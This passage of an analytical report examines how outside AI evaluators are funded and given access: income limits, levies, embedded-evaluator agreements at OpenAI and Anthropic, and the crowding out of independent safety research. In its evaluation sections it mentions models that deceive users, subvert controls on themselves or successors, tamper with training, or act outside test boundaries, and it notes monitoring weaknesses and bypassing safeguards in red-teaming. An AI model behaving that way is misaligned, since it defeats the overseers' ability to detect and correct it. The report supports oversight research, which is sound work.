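**Random assignment** would strengthen such a fund. Suppose five evaluators are qualified to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The fund could exclude any with a disclosed conflict of interest and pick one of the rest at random. The developer could object only by naming a specific conflict, and the fund would publish the objection. This would work with as few as three candidates, although in the smallest specialities the fund might have to train more evaluators first.

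**Limits on one client's share of an auditor's income** come from accountancy. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council doesn't allow a firm to audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 per cent of the firm's fee income. For unlisted companies the limit is 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and such limits are an obvious candidate.

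A limit of 10 or 15 per cent on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client would be difficult to meet in AI because there are so few large developers. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If an evaluator charged all five equally and had no other income, each would provide 20 per cent, which exceeds both limits. The evaluator would need at least a quarter of its income from elsewhere to meet the 15 per cent limit, and at least half to meet the 10 per cent limit. A new evaluator with a single client would exceed either limit immediately. A regulator could phase in the limit over several years, require evaluators to publish each client's share in the meantime, and count free tokens as income at list price.

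**A levy** makes payment compulsory. A 0.1 per cent levy on a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year. That is about 2.4 times what METR spent in 2024, but less than the almost $24 million a year that METR's more recent fundraising of $71 million would provide if spread over three years. A levy on one such developer could thus pay for roughly one large evaluator at today's scale, and a levy on five would raise $100 million.

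The choice of what to tax matters too. A young developer with revenue of $500 million and capital spending of $20 billion would pay only $500,000 under this levy, but $10 million under Koivula and Tlaie's formula. Its models might be just as dangerous as an established company's. A levy based on spending would therefore match the risk more closely, but it would have to include rent for computing power, because a developer that rents would have little capital spending.

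A levy also doesn't solve the problem of computing power. If the evaluator used the money to buy tokens from the developer, part of the $20 million would go back to the company that paid it. The law could instead require developers to provide the tokens needed for testing at no charge and forbid them to withhold tokens because of a finding. The levy could then go towards salaries, training and repeat checks.

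More money would not immediately produce more evaluators either. METR struggled to hire even after raising money, and a new fund might at first only raise the salaries of the same few people. Spending a fifth of the $20 million on training, or $4 million a year, could support 40 trainees at $100,000 each. Some would no doubt leave to work for developers, but evaluation organizations could then start to replace people who have serious conflicts of interest instead of only disclosing the conflicts.

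## The terms on which evaluators work inside a developer

Even an evaluator with secure funding needs a developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, as METR did at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators have staff who work inside a developer with access to internal systems, under an agreement about what they may see and publish. In autumn 2026, developers and evaluators were arguing over the wording of these agreements, which largely determines how far readers can rely on the resulting reports.

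Testing a model from outside, shortly before its release, misses risks that arise within the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples. A model in internal use could tamper with the training of its successor, and the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo earns its income from this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the breach is still a good example.

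### The September pledges and the Forum's five conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters, he said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

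These pledges were short, and they left the important words undefined. An employee could be a senior safety researcher who can read all the training code, or a new recruit in the sales department. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which set out what the promises would have to mean in practice. It has five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
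2. The developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
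4. The developer doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding continues.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The fifth condition is demanding but easy to check. If OpenAI's own risk team can search the records of every training run and the evaluator can search only one, OpenAI hasn't met it. The fourth condition is harder to enforce, because a developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, without having to give a reason.

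The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several work for evaluators, which would have a stronger bargaining position under the conditions, but many others are academics with no such stake. Reuters had counted more than 200 signatures by October.

### The October negotiations

The companies were less generous in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

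Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

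The sources were anonymous, and if they were on the other side of the negotiation, they may have described Anthropic's opening demand as its settled position. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. Its reason is understandable, since a team new to its systems may misread them. But a right to comment would be enough to correct such mistakes, and a right to approve also lets Anthropic block correct findings. The rule could also make it harder for new evaluators to establish a reputation, and the field has too few evaluators.

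By October, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but had not settled what evaluators could see or how they would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it could refuse to approve Faculty's first report. Any other business Accenture does with Anthropic also matters, because the Forum's first condition rules out significant commercial ties.

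The most complete terms evaluators have published since then come from their agreements with OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement.

### How to read an access agreement

The first terms to check are who chose the evaluator and who can reject its staff. A developer has good reason to vet outsiders who work in its offices, but it could abuse a veto that requires no stated grounds. If it rejected the person who found the most serious problem last time, nobody outside could tell whether it was protecting its secrets or avoiding a tough examiner. An agreement can limit the veto to listed grounds, such as security and conflicts of interest, and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected.

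How much a clean report would show depends on the assessment's scope. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer didn't intend) in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and receives rewards for good ones. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, METR would set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI's announcement limits the assessment to this one run, and Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Even if METR did its work well, the assessment could miss serious problems in a different run.

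The terms also cover evaluators' access to models, records and people. Records and people matter most for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

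Access to people is narrower. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved.

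A redaction clause should state the permitted grounds for removing material, set a deadline for the developer's requests, and let the evaluator say that something is missing. The last provision is the easiest to overlook, but readers may take a report as complete if it shows no sign of a deletion.

A right to redact also differs from a right to approve, which lets a developer stop the entire report rather than just remove a trade secret. Contract wording can blur this difference. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" as everything the evaluator learns on site, the developer can veto the report even if the word "approval" never appears.

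Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Say an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish testimony that no document supports.

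Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disagreements between the two organizations go first to a contact person at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise them with the committee directly. This is better than leaving the final decision to the managers whose work Transluce is examining, but the terms name no arbitrator outside OpenAI's structure.

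The agreement may not mention the last item, the next visit. If the developer alone decides whether an evaluator can return, every other protection is weaker, because the evaluator knows that an unwelcome report might prevent another visit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. A contract for three visits, with dates fixed in advance, would remove much of that pressure from the first two reports.

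### Transluce's terms against the five conditions

On 13 November, Transluce published unusually clear terms for a six-week review at OpenAI. Its staff are to work there from early December, reviewing how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The table compares the terms with the Forum's letter.

| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms with OpenAI | Met? |
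|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | No fee, and Transluce controls the report. OpenAI covers computing power, supplies devices and workspace, and must approve the staff | Largely |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organisations, but its first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards. Transluce's terms don't mention comparing conclusions with the other three | Partly |
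| Openness, with narrow redactions | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A board committee gets the full report. OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation | No published promise about lawsuits, funding or future access | No |
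| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents. OpenAI decides on further access | No |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, so he presumably knew how far the pilot fell short. He may have judged that six weeks of limited access were better than none, especially since both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027. But they haven't settled its details, and OpenAI could still drop it.

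The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If an unreleased model deceived its users in 30 of 100 test conversations and the released one did so in 3, Transluce could publish only the second figure. The public would learn nothing about the more deceptive model, even though evaluators work inside a developer mainly to examine models that outsiders can't test. The ban is less of an obstacle to answering Transluce's main question, whether OpenAI's tests work, because Transluce can illustrate flaws in a test with a released model.

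The board committee would see both figures because it gets the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad result from the people who oversee them. The committee can question the managers or press for changes, but outsiders won't know whether it did so unless it publishes a response. The committee could commit to publishing one within, say, 60 days without revealing OpenAI's trade secrets.

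The redaction clause is also wider than it needs to be. The Forum would allow redactions only for critical interests, while "non-public information" could cover almost anything Transluce sees on site. Transluce's right to say when restrictions have affected its conclusions is a safeguard against misuse, but it doesn't give readers any important evidence OpenAI removes.

### How the other agreements compare

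Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

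Testing specific claims makes the results easier to interpret. A report that calls OpenAI "broadly responsible" would be hard to disprove, but a single documented attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim. But OpenAI might never have made a claim about the most worrying matter, which is a good reason to let evaluators add their own claims once they have begun investigating.

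Apollo's terms on redaction are somewhat better than Transluce's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can cite that exclusion in a dispute, but how much it helps depends on whether Apollo can show why OpenAI wanted a passage removed, and a developer will rarely admit that it objects to an unfavourable finding. Transluce's terms, though, make the route to the board committee explicit.

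The agreement soon led to a public dispute. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion. Researchers at Nightingale gave a similar warning. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of one model's training. An OpenAI technical employee replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model, and the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was committed to safety.

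A list of the stages of training that Apollo can examine would settle the factual disagreement. If the employee is right, Apollo has the most relevant evidence for its first claim, about what training rewards. To assess the third claim, it would still need logs from the models that OpenAI's staff use. Either way, Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its access in public has already been useful, because the complaint appeared less than three weeks after the announcement, early enough for OpenAI to widen the access before the pilot ends.

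Goodfire's arrangement looks the least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of models during training, and OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz says this resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that has been a takeover target, and could become one again, has a conflict of interest. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, even though it shouldn't be treated as outside oversight.

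Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company could dictate different terms to each evaluator. Some variation makes sense, because reviewing a set of tests requires less access than searching a training run for misbehaviour. But a developer that negotiates separately can offer each evaluator the least that evaluator will accept. The four evaluators could prevent this by agreeing on common minimum terms for redaction and publication before they sign, as the Forum's letter invites them to do.

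### How terms shaped two earlier reviews

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Both reviews are finished, so they are better evidence than the November agreements of how terms affect a report.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited the researchers for two days. According to Reuters, the investigation grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the third, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on less complete records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the review, but it was not obliged to.

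OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report and gave feedback. METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents.

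This disclosure is rare, candid first-hand evidence that worry about future access can affect a report. The motive was at least partly public-spirited, since a harsh report might have kept every evaluator out after the next incident. But readers can't tell from the disclosure which judgements were affected, and a change of emphasis can matter a great deal to someone who reads only the summary. Evaluators could protect themselves by lodging a draft with a board committee or a public institute before the developer comments on it, so that someone could later compare it with the final version.

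The second review, a pilot of embedded evaluation, ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises.

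METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Evaluators can therefore find problems that a developer's own staff have missed, even on restrictive terms. That benefits the public even if the report is never published in full.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. Some omissions are easy to justify, since nobody should publish instructions for getting round a safeguard. But OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed a dangerous technical detail or an embarrassing conclusion.

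By November, Transluce and Apollo had both secured the right to say when restrictions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood had said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and at least on this point they were. Evaluators can evidently improve the terms by bargaining with public pressure behind them, but OpenAI could ask for the old terms again next year.

### The dismissed employees

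OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluation came into further doubt when it dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to Boise State Public Radio, the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

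OpenAI disputes that it is retreating. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her statement doesn't explain why the three lost their jobs, and the radio report gives no reason from either side. The report therefore doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators.

The former employees know better than most outsiders what access a safety researcher at OpenAI normally has, but they have just lost their jobs and may think badly of the company. Their claim that the access isn't "employee-like" doesn't depend on their word, because Transluce says the same of its own agreement.

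Whatever the reason for the dismissals, losing a technical contact can delay an evaluator, because that person knows where the records are and which ones are incomplete. If finding and briefing a replacement took two weeks, a six-week assessment would lose a third of its time. An agreement can guard against this by naming a deputy from the start.

The dismissals may also make other employees more cautious. An engineer who sees a colleague lose his job after working closely with evaluators may keep quiet, even if the two events were unrelated. Apollo must also involve OpenAI if an unapproved employee approaches it, which would make that engineer even more nervous. OpenAI could reduce the fear by promising in writing not to penalise staff for truthful conversations with assessors and letting them raise safety concerns confidentially.

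### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for keeping some information private. Evaluators who move between competing companies could carry valuable methods with them, even unintentionally. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

An observer may stop a leak but would also hear every question and answer, so staff would probably say less, and the company would learn early what the evaluators suspected. Logging what evaluators copy from company devices would protect secrets with less harm to the evaluation. The limit on simultaneous work is reasonable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to organisations, METR could work at only one developer at a time, and with so few qualified evaluators, some developers might have nobody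 to examine them.

Security is another good reason for care. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside a test's intended boundaries. Some such tests involve deliberately lowering a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a mistake can harm people outside the test. This is a strong reason to control where and how evaluators run dangerous tests, and to let them use the developer's own secure systems, but not to control their conclusions.

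*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train its model to answer them, which is one reason OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems caused so much concern. Transluce may use some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but it will run them on OpenAI's equipment, so its agreement should specify whether OpenAI may keep or study the tests afterwards.

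The hardest cases are those in which a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a developer might find a cheap way to reward a model for finishing long tasks, but the method might also reward the model for hiding its mistakes. An evaluator couldn't fully explain the danger without describing the method. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

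In that case the evaluator could publish the danger and its severity, and give the method only to a board committee and a public institute. The agreement could also set a date when redactions expire, so that researchers could eventually check the evaluator's reasoning. A detail about training may be very valuable at launch but worth little two years later. Exceptions for security would still be necessary, because an unfixed flaw stays dangerous however old it is.

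### Access is not the same as evidence

Even generous terms don't guarantee a reliable finding, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. An evaluator could have a desk, a company laptop and a pass to every room and still lack the records or time to answer its question.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Transluce's agreement leaves the last problem unresolved, because it does not commit OpenAI to delaying a release, or even responding publicly, if Transluce finds that the company's tests don't work.

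An evaluation's scope alone can make a report that found no problems nearly meaningless. If one of a developer's 20 training runs produced a deceptive model, an evaluator who examines one run at random has a 5 per cent chance of examining that run, and an evaluator who examines ten has a 50 per cent chance. If the developer chooses the run, the chance could be close to zero, or unusually high if the developer honestly directs the evaluator to the run it is most worried about. Readers of the report need to know who chose the runs and how.

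Rare behaviour is difficult to find even with complete records. If a model conceals something in one of every 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an example. A 95 per cent chance requires reading about 30,000. No team can read that many by hand in six weeks, which explains why the investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on AI agents despite the agents' poorer judgement. Better access wouldn't have given them good methods for understanding what AI agents are doing when many of them work together. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later acknowledged that such methods were lacking, according to Mother Jones.

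An evaluator also can't easily tell what it hasn't received. METR and Redwood noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, but they might have missed more carefully chosen omissions. The mutual-privacy paper notes that evaluators may need assurance that what the developer gives them is accurate and reliable. One way to get it is to ask for an index of every training run before choosing which to examine, and then compare the index with the company's records of computing use. If the records show 12 large runs and the index lists 11, the evaluator can ask for the missing run.

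Evaluators need much less access to show that a flaw exists than to support a claim that they found none. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring with two researchers in three weeks, which was enough because a demonstrated flaw is valid even if the evaluator saw little else. To support a statement that a model shows no sign of subversion, an evaluator needs broad records, a fair choice of runs and methods that would probably have caught the behaviour. If Apollo reports no attempts at subversion on its current terms, readers can infer only that it found none in the material OpenAI let it examine.

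## How outside researchers are crowded out, and how to measure it

Apollo and Transluce could at least negotiate with OpenAI over what they would see, but most people who study AI safety have no agreement with any developer. They use the public version of a model, under the same terms as other customers, with whatever computing power they can afford. To show that developers are crowding these researchers out, a critic needs evidence that developers have reduced independent work below the level it would otherwise have reached.

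### Why a falling share is not proof

Suppose that outsiders publish 100 safety papers in a year and developers publish 50. A few years later, outsiders publish 150 and developers 300. Outsiders now publish 50 per cent more papers than before, and their share has fallen from 67 to 33 per cent only because developers' output grew sixfold.

These figures don't show that developers had no effect either, because neither the share nor the total measures how many papers outsiders would have published if developers hadn't hired their best people. If growing public interest would have raised the outsiders' output to 200 papers, but this hiring kept it to 150, they lost 50 papers while publishing more than ever.

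Comparing the output of two fields can be misleading, because a field can lose its lead while still growing. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 and overtook papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and kept a fairly steady share of all papers.

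### Who publishes safety research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count posted on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It then searched the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations and funders that includes developers as well as non-profits. Papers without such a tie rose from 4 of 9 (44 per cent) in 2019 to 804 of 954 (84 per cent) in 2026.

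Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable texts, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers. But the researchers on the remaining papers aren't all outside participants, because the list doesn't include every company or corporate grant. The count also leaves out research that developers publish only on their own websites.

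*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies and 795 from six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It included papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, after dividing credit among co-authors' institutions. Because the study covers only 11 chosen institutions, it can't show what share of the whole field's research they produce.

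Industry's share of AI research also depends on what is counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the industry-funded share of papers at 0.6 per cent in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers papers on large general-purpose models and attributes about 22 per cent of them to companies. For the models themselves, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of notable ones came from industry by 2024.

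### Hiring

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. This is consistent with crowding out, but the number staying at universities could still have risen if universities were training many more PhDs.

Stronger evidence would be a lasting drop in a group's safety research after a developer hired some of its members, compared with similar groups that lost nobody. An investigator should also count what the former members publish after they leave. If a university loses three specialists to a developer and they publish nothing for two years, the public has lost their findings as well as their independence from the industry.

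Developers' staff can also bring new people into the field. In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind's researchers led 42 safety papers and contributed to another 65 that others led. Some of those 65 probably wouldn't exist without a mentor from the company. Researchers could test whether this help builds independent capacity by checking whether the junior authors later publish safety research without a developer's involvement.

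### Computing power, credits and grants

A researcher can test a public model by paying for each query, but training or altering a model can require expensive hardware. Crowding out would mean that developers' demand for this hardware raised prices until outsiders abandoned projects they could once afford. A group that could never afford the hardware was excluded but not crowded out.

Some useful evaluations need little computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that needed only about 20 hours of processor time. A Spanish team used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. The African hospitals supplied scans but had no documented role in the design or analysis, and cheaper hardware alone wouldn't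 have changed that.

The team selected 12 African evaluation projects from more than 200 sources, and three researchers coded who controlled each one. African researchers led the design of eight, but they also controlled the computing power and other resources in only two of these, Sunbird's and a South African study of language in tweets. The team rated only these two projects highly independent. It acknowledges that the link between controlling resources and independence is partly built into its definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. The projects also aren't a representative sample.

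Free credits from developers and cloud companies made several of the projects possible. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used Microsoft credits to train and test a small model for African languages. Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, relied on free OpenAI credits to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI. These programmes brought people in, but the providers could change the terms.

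| Programme | Length and renewal | Published rules on what researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Tied to a project, and researchers must reapply | None found, though the usage policy applies |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Tied to a project, and researchers must reapply | None found, though the usage policy applies |
| Google research credits | Credits expire each cycle, and researchers must compete for more | None found |
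| Microsoft Azure credits | As long as the credit agreement lasts, then reapply | None found |

The table follows Adan and colleagues, who found no programme offering long-term access that renews automatically. The sums can also be small, as with OpenAI's programme, which has offered up to $1,000 in credits. If testing one model in one language costs $50, $1,000 covers two models in ten languages and leaves nothing to repeat the tests when the next model comes out. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of support.

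Cash grants can support much larger projects. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for research on controlling highly capable AI, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024, so a university would have taken a risk by hiring staff in the hope of a second round. Developers and philanthropists also provided more than $10 million to start the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund in 2023.

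Grants from AI developers add new work if recipients do research they couldn't otherwise have done. They displace independent work if recipients drop a project critical of the developer for one it prefers, or avoid criticism in the hope of another grant. Company funding of AI academics was common before the current boom. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, of the AI professors whose funding could be traced at four leading universities, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

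### Unreleased models and usage data

None of the 12 African projects documented access to a model before its release. Their teams could find a fault that the developer later fixed, but they couldn't delay a release.

Some tests require a copy of the model with its safeguards lowered, which developers have good reason not to give to everyone who asks. They could more easily give every version a public identification number, which needn't reveal anything about how the model works, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Researchers could then tell whether a result applies to the model people are using.

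Developers also hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted academics limited samples of these records, with privacy protections, and to let accredited auditors see more. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would benefit from real conversations over several months, which a laboratory test can't easily imitate.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show which evaluations outsiders can do without a developer's help and which they can't. They scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, nearly all from outsiders, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ran from zero, if a source didn't cover the subject, to three, if it gave enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged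 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from the method. The team searched for outside studies of each subject, while a developer's release report scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail was reported, not the quality of the test. Still, the results show that outsiders did substantial work on bias and offensive content using only the public model. They did very little on the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, because they would need the developer to say who did the work and where. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the subject.

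A developer crowds out research through access if it stops outsiders' studies by withdrawing data or a model they were using. It does the reverse when it gives outsiders new access. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its o3 models, though it decided which applicants to accept.

Open models give outside researchers more access because they can download and use them without asking permission. Silva and the LessWrong team both used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to sort tens of thousands of papers. Reading that many abstracts by hand would have been impractical for a small group, so a developer's open models helped outsiders study the field.

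### The choice of research questions

Developers influence research even when they don't pay for it, because students and conference reviewers notice what leading companies consider important. Silva found that three subjects accounted for 72 per cent of 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks on models to expose weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended. Only 13 papers were mainly about auditing and third-party evaluation, and 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears in reports outside conferences, so the low count doesn't show that nobody tests for them.

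Strauss and colleagues looked for research on risks that arise once people use a model, including misinformation, medical errors and persuasion. These subjects appeared in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The team blames commercial incentives and a preoccupation with human extinction for the companies' neglect. But universities neglected the same subjects almost as much, perhaps because they copied the companies' priorities or lacked the data.

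Commercial incentives affect what developers report. One employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The team conducted ten interviews, too few to show how common this is, but the account fits a marked decline in reporting on environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023.

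Researchers could test whether developers steer outsiders' questions by comparing what academics study before and after receiving a developer's grant, and doing the same for applicants who narrowly missed one. If only the recipients moved from studying bias to studying interpretability, the grant probably influenced them. Grants could also have the opposite effect, if a developer funded neglected subjects and attracted people who had never studied them.

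### Terms of service and the call for a safe harbour

Safety testing can require researchers to do things that a developer's terms of service forbid, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or producing harmful text. Researchers who do this risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and more than 100 researchers signed an accompanying open letter that March.

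The letter asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualified for access, to prevent developers from favouring friendly researchers.

Several developers already protected people who looked for security holes, but those protections did not necessarily cover other research, such as tests for racial bias. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, and Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed what they found.

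Later programmes mostly protected selected testers. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited researchers who could defeat its safeguards across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on its protections against biological misuse, but accepted applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. These schemes pay for useful work, but a researcher who can't publish the results contributes little to public oversight.

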